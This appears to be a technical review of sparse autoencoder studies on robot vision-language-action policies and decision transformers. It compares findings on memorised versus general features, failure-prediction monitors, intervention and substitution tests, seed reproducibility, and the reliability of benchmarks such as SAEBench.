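Several teams have trained sparse autoencoders on vision-language-action policies (VLAs), which control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They found features for stages of a task, such as lining up the gripper above an object, and changing some of these features changes what the robot does. The teams disagree about how common such features are. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) classifies 89–99.6% of its features, depending on the policy, as memorised from particular training episodes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) argues that this figure depends on how researchers train the autoencoder and name its features.

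### How a robot policy arranges its tokens

At each step, a VLA receives one or more camera images and the instruction. An image encoder cuts each image into patches and turns every patch into a token. In OpenVLA, which builds on the language model Llama 2, the image tokens come first, then the instruction, then the action. An action is seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. OpenVLA predicts them one after another, starting at the last token of the instruction, as a language model continues a sentence.

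The policy π0.5 uses two transformers with 18 layers each. A vision-language backbone called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the backbone's results through attention. It refines random noise over several passes into a chunk of upcoming actions, so its action tokens together represent a short stretch of the future.

A decision transformer reads many timesteps, with three tokens for each. π0.5 has 768 image tokens for a single timestep. OpenVLA's input is only the current image and the instruction, with no record of earlier actions, so any feature that tracks progress has to rely on the image. VLAs also receive no return-to-go, so a feature associated with failure can't simply reflect a low requested return, as it might in a decision transformer.

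Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks. One of the suites, LIBERO-10, has longer tasks. Swann and colleagues also used DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots in many different places. Besides theirs and Ahmed and colleagues', the main studies are *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* and a study of success and failure by Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* Their autoencoders differ in almost every setting:

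| Study | Policies | Layers | Input to the autoencoder | Features | Active at once | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swann and colleagues | π0.5, OpenVLA | Four in each π0.5 network, five in OpenVLA | Average of all tokens in a timestep | 2,048, or 1,024 in the action expert | 100, or 64 in the action expert | 1,693 from LIBERO and 2,000 from DROID for π0.5, 428 for OpenVLA |
| *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | Five VLAs | All | Single action tokens or their average | 4 or 8 times the layer's width | 64 | Over 420,000 across all experiments |
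| *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* | π0.5, OpenVLA | Four in each network | Single tokens | 32,768 for OpenVLA, 2,048 and 1,024 for π0.5 | 64 on average | 50 per task |
| Rogers and colleagues | OpenVLA | First | Average of the image tokens | 2,048 | 64 | 500 from LIBERO-10 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5, LingBot-VLA | 20 in OpenVLA, 22 in LingBot-VLA, up to three in π0.5 | Single tokens | 4 times the layer's width | About 30 to 125 on average | 200 per OpenVLA suite |

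### Features for the stages of a task

Swann and colleagues looked for features whose activity coincided with visible events in the recordings. In π0.5, one feature was active when the gripper grasped or released an object, and another while the arm carried the object. A feature in the DROID version became active at transitions between stages. In an episode where the robot moved eight bottles, this feature switched on 16 times, twice per bottle.

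The researchers then added a feature's direction to the activations during simulated episodes, testing each feature on three tasks. Strengthening a feature for lining up above an object made the arm hover there without grasping the object. Strengthening the carrying feature made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Many other features with equally clear patterns of activity had little or no predictable effect.

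Robot policies can be steered without a sparse autoencoder. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, had already changed a robot's speed and direction of movement using directions from the feedforward layers. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used linear probes for a similar purpose. Khan and colleagues (2025) steered a vision-language-action model with sparse autoencoders in an earlier workshop paper, but according to Swann and colleagues, they didn't examine whether the features were interpretable.

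A person who watches videos for events that match a feature may see patterns that aren't there. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* avoids this by defining the events before looking at any features. A program approximates the path of the robot's hand with straight lines, using the fewest points that keep the error within a set limit. These points gave about four to seven key moments per rollout. The program then groups moments from the same task that have similar images, robot positions and timing, and keeps the groups that occur in at least half of the episodes. A feature scores highly if its activity spikes, rises or falls around these moments.

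The researchers switched off the highest-scoring features one at a time and measured how often the robot still completed its task. For comparison, they did the same with the features that were most active over the whole task and with random live ones:

| Part of the policy | No change | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
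| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity predicted its importance better than its average strength did. In π0.5, timing was not a better predictor. Removing any single feature from the backbone had little effect, while removing almost any strongly active feature from the action expert made it fail. A drop from 96.4% to 0.8% after removing a feature is therefore not evidence that the feature represents a particular event.

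Smaller changes to the action expert were more informative. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 trials. This feature came from the random sample, not the event ranking. On a real robot, scaling features in the action expert's last layer changed how close the arm came to the chips named in the instruction, but the researchers couldn't reliably control which colour it approached.

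Ahmed and colleagues fixed features at 1.5 times their highest recorded value. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the intended direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 directions of movement. In π0.5, the features controlled movement along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. For example, the feature for moving in the positive x direction reduced such moves from 36% of steps to 6%. A feature can evidently predict an action accurately and still push the policy away from it.

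### General or memorised?

Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, and memorised if it responds to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. They measured four properties of each feature:

- its coverage $c$, the share of episodes in which it is ever active
- its onset count $o$, the average number of times it switches on in those episodes
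- its peak activation $a$, averaged over the same episodes
- its run length $\ell$, the average share of the episode for which it stays on each time

They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and fitted a logistic regression to the labels. For LIBERO, the result was

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Applied to every live feature, the classifiers gave these results:

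| Policy and data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on LIBERO, backbone | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 on DROID, backbone | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

A memorised feature can still be easy to interpret. In a random sample of 120 features, the researchers could interpret 95.

The percentages depend heavily on the classifier. It matched all but one of the hand labels when tested on features left out of the fit, but the researchers had excluded ambiguous features and had used some of the same statistics to assign the labels. The formula also favours features that switch on repeatedly. The scores below are for made-up features with a peak activation of 0.5, using the published coefficients for both datasets:

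| Made-up feature | Onsets | Coverage | Run length | LIBERO score | DROID score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active four times in every episode | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| Active once in every episode | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Active once in half of the episodes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Active for most of one rare scene | 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

With 0.5 as the dividing line, a feature that marks the end of every task would count as memorised under the LIBERO classifier but as general under the DROID classifier. One reason to use different formulas is that high coverage means more in a varied dataset. But part of the gap between 97.4% and 89.2% may come from the formulas rather than the policies. In MemoryDT, a perfect feature for "the instruction is a key" might be active once per episode in half of the episodes, and the LIBERO formula would classify it as memorised.

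Rare concepts have the same problem. One DROID feature responded most strongly to a robot grasping chess pieces in a particular office, and more weakly to chess boards elsewhere. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features can fall between general and memorised, and that their method labels some general but rare features as memorised. They consider comparisons between models more reliable than the absolute percentages. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses their four statistics, plus three others, to classify features in VLAs and in models that also predict future images, so any bias in the statistics may carry over.

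The OpenVLA figure is also hard to interpret because the paper names a checkpoint trained on the LIBERO-Spatial suite but takes the activations from LIBERO-Goal, which it describes as matching the policy's training data. If the checkpoint's name is right, the policy was processing unfamiliar tasks, and the result provides little evidence about what it had memorised.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* presents other evidence for memorisation, but it is weak. The researchers recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into the policy while it ran with a different scene and instruction. Excluding near-ties, the policy's actions resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current task in 99.6% of comparisons. But the copying overwrote the last two layers of the action expert at every action token. Very little computation follows those layers, so almost any policy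 would repeat the recorded actions, whether or not it had memorised them.

The same objection applies to their test on a real robot arm. After they moved the target object by 10–15 cm, the copied activations sent the arm to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without them, the arm went to the new position, which is evidence against the policy being tied to fixed coordinates.

Other results in the study are better evidence that π0.5 relies on familiar scenes. When told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. The study also cites a benchmark on which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after small changes to the positions of objects. But when Ahmed and colleagues moved objects by up to 12–13 cm and rotated them by up to 45°, π0.5 still succeeded in 70% of 400 attempts. How much memorisation researchers see may therefore depend on the tasks and the kind of change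 they test.

Ahmed and colleagues object mainly to averaging. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a timestep, most of which describe image patches, so a fact that the policy represents at only one instruction or action token could easily disappear. Swann and colleagues also tried keeping tokens separate, after averaging those within each image, but found the resulting features generally less interpretable.

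Experiments in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* support the concern for some policies. When the researchers replaced π0.5's action-token activations with reconstructions, the policy succeeded in 81% of rollouts with an autoencoder trained on single tokens but in only 3% with one trained on token averages. In X-VLA, the autoencoder trained on averages did better (80% against 51%), and in a third policy the choice made no difference. Because these experiments averaged action tokens, they don't directly show what Swann and colleagues lost by averaging the backbone's tokens.

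Ahmed and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on single tokens and labeled features with a fixed rule instead of by hand. They wrote a list of concepts in advance, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. They kept the name only if both conditions also held on new episodes, the feature was active in at least five of those episodes, and no single episode supplied more than half of its activity.

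For π0.5 on LIBERO, the dictionaries contained features for 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for individual activation coordinates and 8 to 11 for random directions. In OpenVLA, feature names also remained valid on a task that Ahmed and colleagues excluded from all fitting, while neurons and the dictionary from an untrained copy of the model yielded no valid names. Two dictionaries trained from different random starting points shared 81–83% of their named features. These results are good evidence that the policies contain reusable features.

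Swann and colleagues measured the share of features that are general, while Ahmed and colleagues counted the concepts that have at least one feature, so their results contradict each other less directly than they seem to. In the real robot's task of putting a pot and its lid on a stove, at most 150 of the backbone's 8,192 features (1.8%) kept their names on new attempts. That is close to the 2.6% that Swann and colleagues classified as general in π0.5 on LIBERO. The features without names aren't necessarily memorised, because the list of concepts covered only the robot's movements, the objects and the stages of the task.

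The new task was also new only to the autoencoder and the naming rule. OpenVLA had probably been trained on demonstrations of it, because its published LIBERO versions are each trained on a whole suite. The result therefore shows that OpenVLA uses the same features for several tasks it was trained on, but not that it would use them for a task it has never seen. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports a similar result. Switching off OpenVLA's event features reduced success about as much on other tasks in the suite as on the targeted tasks.

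Together, the studies suggest that VLAs contain a modest number of reusable features for grasping, carrying and moving, and many more that respond to narrower situations. Nobody has reliably measured how many of these narrower features encode particular training episodes. Doing so would require comparing a feature's response to a training episode with its response to a new episode that looks almost the same.

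### Do sparse features predict failure better?

Rogers and colleagues ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10, and it succeeded 51.6% of the time. At each timestep, they used the average activations from the previous 40 steps to predict whether the robot would eventually fail. They trained one simple classifier on the sparse features and another on the original activations.

They also estimated when each failure became unavoidable. They reset the simulator to saved moments in the episode and ran the policy four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return was the moment after which these runs almost never succeeded. A warning before that point could still be useful.

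Ahmed and colleagues used only their named features and kept track of how long each had been active and how often it had switched on or off. Their comparison monitor used the full activations. The table gives both studies' AUROC for telling failed episodes from successful ones:

| Policy and tasks | Original activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10, all timesteps | 0.80 | 0.81 |
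| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10, before the point of no return | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

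The first two rows come from Rogers and colleagues and the others from Ahmed and colleagues. The sparse features score higher in four rows, lower in four and the same in two. The 95% confidence intervals for the scores before the point of no return overlap widely (0.57–0.74 and 0.62–0.79), so the difference there is promising but uncertain. Rogers and colleagues trained their autoencoder on all 500 rollouts, including those they later used for testing, though without success labels.

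There is little reason to expect an autoencoder's code to predict failure much better than the original activations do. The autoencoder computes the code from those activations, so the code can't contain information about failure that they lack. It can only make the information easier for a simple classifier to use.

Ahmed and colleagues also report that a combined monitor, which takes the highest of three scores, reached 0.93 on LIBERO-Object and 0.97 on LIBERO-Goal. Some of the gain may come from the additional classifiers. On π0.5 in simulation, the basic sparse monitor raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes instead of 6%, and it typically detected a failure 10 steps after it began instead of 25.

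A monitor can also score well by recognising difficult tasks. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Based on these rates, a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 rollouts. Rogers and colleagues' sparse monitor scored 0.68 in the first 80 steps and 0.71 before the point of no return. The scene usually reveals the task, so the early warnings may largely reflect the task's difficulty. Comparing successes and failures within each task would remove this effect.

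Some of the "failure features" may have the same explanation. For each feature, Rogers and colleagues took the 30 rollouts in which it was most active and counted the successes. Three of the four features most strongly associated with failure had one success each among their 30 rollouts, but all of those rollouts came from the task of putting two moka pots on a stove, which OpenVLA completed in only 6 of 50 attempts. A random selection of 30 rollouts from this task would contain at most one success about 3% of the time. With 2,048 features, a few such results could easily occur by chance.

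The 30 rollouts that activated feature 480 most came from four tasks, and 29 of them were failures. In the moka-pot tasks, the feature was active when the gripper reached a pot but failed to move it. In another task, it was active while the robot held a mug near an open microwave. Rogers and colleagues regard such features as markers of success or failure, not causes. They used activations from OpenVLA's first layer, averaged over image tokens, so feature 480 may mostly represent what a stuck robot looks like.

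The best argument for sparse features is that they might explain a failure as well as predict it. Ahmed and colleagues asked a language model to describe what had gone wrong, using the record of named features. Its descriptions usually matched the record, but it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. The researchers think their concepts don't cover enough stages of the tasks.

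A decision transformer can fail at a task by mistake or because the requested return was 0. A failure monitor would also have to distinguish these cases, because it could predict the second from the return-to-go alone. Training and testing the monitor only on episodes with a high requested return would avoid this problem.

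## How can one tell whether a feature matters to the agent's behaviour?

A feature's name describes when the feature is active. To find out whether the agent uses the feature, a researcher has to change it and observe what the agent does. The feature's effect can differ from what its name suggests, as Ahmed and colleagues found in π0.5.

### From looking at a feature to changing it

The easiest test is to collect the situations in which a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. This suggests a meaning, but the strongest activations may not be typical. In MemoryDT, a feature's 20 strongest activations might all come from episodes with a key instruction, even though the feature is also weakly active whenever the agent reaches the turn. A clear pattern also doesn't mean that another autoencoder would find the same feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn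 Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes features with convincing explanations that had no counterpart in a second autoencoder.

Precision and recall are a stricter test because they use all of a feature's activations, as in the board-game studies. They can still mislead when two concepts occur together. If the test episodes are all successful and the key is always on the left, "the instruction is a key" and "the agent is about to turn left" are true in exactly the same episodes. A test set that includes all four variants, wrong turns and several requested returns separates the two concepts. Even perfect scores show only that the information is present at that token, and later layers may not use it.

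The next test changes the feature while keeping the history fixed. If feature $j$ has strength $f_j$ and direction $d_j$, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + (f'_j - f_j)\,d_j$$

where $f'_j$ is the new strength. The edit starts from the original activation, so everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays in place. Otherwise, damage from poor reconstruction would look like an effect of the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) defines three edits of this kind. Zero-ablation sets the feature to zero, mean-ablation sets it to its average, and steering adds a fixed amount of its direction whether or not it was active.

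An edit's effect can depend on its size. That study steers by only a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes. In MemoryDT, some cases respond to the instruction almost like a switch, so a small edit might have no effect where a full reversal would change the turn. Testing a range of sizes is therefore safer.

With a fixed history, any change in the action scores must come from the edit, so a change is strong evidence about that one decision. Finding no change is weaker evidence, because later layers may get the same information from another token, as they probably did in the maze models. All of Bloom and Bailey's tests in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* used fixed histories that ended at the turn, so they don't show which target the agent would have reached.

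To find that out, one has to make the same edits during rollouts. Because MemoryDT sometimes looks back, an agent with an edited instruction might turn the wrong way, see the real key and correct itself, which a test on a fixed history would not show.

Rollouts are harder to interpret because an agent can fail for many reasons. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports that switching off OpenVLA's event features reduced its success, and that the top three features accounted for nearly all of the drop. The average effect of a group of features can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

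### Running the agent on reconstructed activations

A researcher can test the whole dictionary at once with a substitution test, which replaces the activations at one hook point with their reconstructions and leaves the rest of the network unchanged while the agent acts. If the dictionary has captured the information the later layers use, the agent should behave as before.

Action agreement is how often the original and substituted models prefer the same action after the same history, and the return in rollouts shows how much their disagreements matter. If the agent samples its actions, even two runs of the original model will differ, so the comparison needs a baseline from repeated runs of that model.

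High agreement at each step can still mean many changed episodes. If the models agree with probability $p$ at each step and errors are independent, the chance that $n$ steps are all unchanged is $p^n$. With 99% agreement, this is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ for 100 steps:

| Agreement per step | 6 steps unchanged | 50 steps unchanged | 100 steps unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 8% | 0.6% |
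| 99% | 94% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Errors are rarely independent, though. If they all occurred in the same 1% of episodes, 99% agreement would leave 99% of episodes unchanged. Their position within an episode also matters. MemoryDT's best route has six actions, and only the turn depends on the instruction. If a dictionary lost the instruction completely, the agent might still walk forward correctly and choose its turn at random. Average agreement would be 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, but the agent would reach the correct target only half the time. Researchers should therefore report agreement at the turn separately.

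A wrong action can also lead to further errors by taking the agent into a situation outside the training data of both the agent and the autoencoder, where both are less reliable. MemoryDT has some protection because its training data includes detours. An agent trained only on expert play might have seen no examples of recovering from a mistake. Recording the reconstruction error throughout each rollout would show whether it rises after the first changed action.

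The edited activation may be unfamiliar to the network. Setting the key feature to zero without activating the ball feature produces an activation that represents an episode with no instruction, which never occurs in the Memory task. If the agent then behaves oddly, the cause may be the unfamiliar activation rather than the loss of the key feature.

Robot policies can fail when run on reconstructions of their activations. In the event-grounded study, OpenVLA's success rate on reconstructions was near zero for layers 0, 16 and 24 and 34.8% for layer 31, even though the reconstruction scores were good. The unmodified policy succeeded 68.0% of the time in the study's ablation experiments. π0.5 tolerated substitution much better.

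*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests one possible reason for such failures. A reconstruction can preserve everything that a newly trained readout could decode, but the model's later layers are frozen and may be unable to use it. The way researchers insert the reconstruction also matters. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, X-VLA and one other policy could work with token averages as long as the researchers wrote the reconstruction back as a residual instead of replacing the activation.

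In a decision transformer, it would help to substitute the dictionary's reconstructions for one token type at a time. A dictionary can score well overall while reconstructing the return-to-go tokens badly, as the calculations of within-type variance showed. If substituting only those tokens makes the agent ignore the requested return, the fault is easy to locate. The separate effects may not add up to the effect of substituting all the tokens, because errors at two token types can cancel or reinforce each other. After the last layer, only the state tokens can affect the action, so a useful check on the code is that substituting the other types there should change nothing.

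### A proposed protocol for "the instruction is a key"

The following protocol is a proposal that no one appears to have carried out. It uses a dictionary trained on MemoryDT's residual stream after the first layer. By then, the model has probably copied the instruction from the first observation to the state token at the turn, so the protocol has to edit both positions.

1. **Choose the features.** Collect episodes that cover all four variants, requested returns of 0 and 0.892, and detours. Measure every feature's precision and recall for "the instruction is a key" at the turn, and do the same for the ball. Select one feature for each, then use new episodes for all later steps. The selected features must score clearly better than one that is always active.

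2. **Swap them on fixed histories.** In an episode with a key instruction, wherever the key feature is active, remove it and add the ball feature:

$$x' = x - f_K d_K + g\,d_B$$

Here $f_K$ is the key feature's current strength, and $g$ is the ball feature's average strength at the same timestep in episodes with a ball instruction. Episodes with a ball instruction need the opposite swap. The effect on the logit difference should be measured as a share of a real swap's effect, as Bloom and Bailey did for their pairs of decoys, where the share was mostly 0.80–0.90. Because this share is unreliable when a real swap has little effect, the eight combinations of variant and return should be reported separately, along with the raw logits.

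3. **Vary the strength.** Repeat the swap at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its full size. This shows whether the response is gradual or has a threshold.

4. **Run the episodes.** Apply the swap at every step and record which target the agent reaches. Sample the actions so that the episodes differ. With 200 episodes for each combination, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 7 percentage points. Then repeat the test with the swap only up to the first turn, to see whether looking back lets the agent recover.

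5. **Substitute the reconstructions.** Run the agent on the dictionary's output without any edit, first for each token type alone and then for all of them. If the agent already fails, a successful feature swap is still informative, but the dictionary is an incomplete account of the activations.

Rollouts can help distinguish a successful swap from general damage to the agent. At a high requested return, a successful swap should send the agent to the wrong target and lower its reward. At a requested return of 0, the agent usually goes to the wrong target already, so the same swap should send it to the right one and raise its reward. A damaged agent that chose at random would reach each target about half the time at either return, so only a real reversal would send it to the wrong target more than half the time at a high return and to the right target more than half the time at a return of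 0.

Each control addresses a different alternative explanation:

| Control | How to construct it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal size | 100 random vectors, each as long as the original edit | Any disturbance this large changes the turn |
| Feature of equal frequency | Features that are active about as often and as strongly but don't track the instruction or the targets | Editing any commonly used feature changes the turn |
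| Another training seed | Several new autoencoders, with features chosen by the same rule | The result was a lucky accident of one training run |

Completely random directions are a weak control because a random edit will barely change anything the network uses. In 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.06. A second set of random vectors should match the covariance of the activations, so that they point mostly in directions where the activations vary.

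The equal-frequency control should also be a feature that is not expected to affect which way the agent turns. A feature for "the key is on the left" is active about as often as the key-instruction feature, but changing it should make the agent turn the other way, so it is a poor control, though a useful second test of the method. Features that represent details of the agent's earlier moves might be suitable controls.

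The researcher should set the criterion for success in advance. A reasonable one is that the swap has an effect of at least 0.8 in six of the eight combinations, exceeds every random control, and gives similar results in most of the other dictionaries. If the features pass on fixed histories but fail in rollouts, the first explanation to check is that the agent is attending back to the instruction.

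### Do standard evaluations identify good dictionaries?

Direct tests of this kind matter because recent studies have found serious weaknesses in the usual scores. All of this evidence comes from language models or artificial data.

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that had random parts. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens of text. One baseline kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another did the same for the encoder. A "soft-frozen" version let the directions move but kept each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its start. They measured targeted editing by whether changing features could alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others:

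| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The variance figures are for JumpReLU, and the editing figures are for BatchTopK. A single feature from a fully frozen decoder could also detect a concept as accurately as one from a trained dictionary (0.70 for both at one sparsity setting). Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

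The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally at right angles to it. The fully frozen versions, which are closer to a true random baseline, did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The results are therefore stronger evidence against some of the scores than against training. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

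Adding a frozen dictionary to the MemoryDT protocol would take little extra work. The dictionary's closest feature to the instruction direction would still be a poor match, so editing that feature should have a much weaker effect. If the feature still passed the test, the test would be too easy.

#### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared between autoencoders with about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M, and 30% between those with about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even across nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

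Agreement was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training and fewer active features. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it required a similarity of 0.7 only between decoder directions. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never.

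The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Removing the stable features still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction far more. Unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, which suggests that autoencoders often find the same information but divide it up differently.

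If two MemoryDT dictionaries differ, researchers should also compare the complete edits from key to ball, which may point in the same direction even if the individual features don't.

Small datasets make features harder to reproduce. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on as few as 5 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the full version. But in a BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the full version's at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

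MemoryDT's training episodes contain perhaps 1.1 million tokens, far fewer than the smallest amount in that study. A gridworld is much simpler than text, so the same percentages may not apply. But good reconstruction from a small recording would not justify trusting the individual features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that features will agree as data grows only under strict conditions. One condition is that the training objective has just one best dictionary, so more episodes can't help if several dictionaries fit equally well.

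#### Features against ordinary probes

If an autoencoder isolates concepts, its features should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They selected the features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with methods that used the original activations, including logistic regression, regression on principal components, and small neural networks.

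Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the ordinary methods improved performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on test data. With enough balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered average performance. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. They also often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data.

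*Position* (2025) replies that these tasks test the wrong use of the method. A probe needs someone to name the concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody has thought of. The distinction is sound, but baselines are still needed. Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoder features to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, and simpler methods gave similar results.

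#### The reliability of the benchmarks

The tests may also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard test suite. He computed each score five times on the same autoencoder, tracked the scores during training, and compared three kinds of score with the known answers on artificial data.

Two of the scores did badly. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes features associated with one class and checks whether only that class becomes harder to detect. At one common setting, the average TPP score was 0.094, but the scores of two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier. A perfect artificial dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, both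 scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse.

A version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks was the most reliable, but even it had difficulty separating similar autoencoders. In a comparison of four variants with three seeds each, only seven of 34 measurements distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

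TPP and SCR both involve removing features, so an intervention isn't automatically a good test. But they measure the effect on a separate classifier, while the MemoryDT protocol measures the effect on the agent's own choices. Chanin recommends abandoning TPP and SCR, and improving the other scores with more datasets and better-trained probes. In a gridworld, researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing features with the simulator's record.

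### When is PCA or a supervised probe enough?

A sparse autoencoder is probably unnecessary for finding a feature like "the instruction is a key". MiniGrid records the instruction in every episode, so a researcher can label the activations and subtract the average for ball episodes from the average for key episodes. If the data are balanced, the difference is a candidate direction. A logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights is almost as simple, and it has a single best solution, so the random seed isn't a problem.

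The supervised direction should then go through the same interventions as the autoencoder's features, because a probe, like a feature, can detect information that the agent never uses. If the supervised direction reverses the turn as well as the autoencoder's swap does, the autoencoder has added nothing for this concept.

A probe can also score well just because there are few distinct situations. In 256 dimensions, a linear probe can separate up to 257 affinely independent points, however they are labelled. If the careful episodes contain only 72 distinct activation vectors, a probe could fit even meaningless labels perfectly. Testing the probe on a held-out variant and training another on shuffled labels would reveal this.

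PCA needs no labels, but its components may not correspond to concepts. Suppose the instruction moves the activation by 3 in either direction along one axis, and the arrangement of the targets moves it by 4 in either direction along a perpendicular axis. The variances are 9 and 16, so PCA separates the two. If both move it by 3, every direction in that plane has a variance of 9, and PCA may return any mixture of the two. Bloom and Bailey reduced this risk by choosing vectors related to the instruction in advance. PCA is enough when someone knows which activations to compare and one concept accounts for most of the difference.

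An unsupervised dictionary could be more useful for things that the simulator doesn't record. MiniGrid records the position of every object, but not whether the agent plans to look back, which of the two playing styles it is imitating, or how it divides requested returns into ranges. Researchers have already thought of these three possibilities and could design probes for them, so a dictionary would show its value by revealing one that nobody had considered.

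Once a researcher has used a dictionary to find a candidate concept, they can write a rule for it, label new episodes and train an ordinary probe. The episodes must be new because a search through thousands of features will turn up some convincing patterns by chance. Interventions can then show whether the agent uses the concept. If the probe's direction works better than the original feature, there is no reason to keep using the feature.
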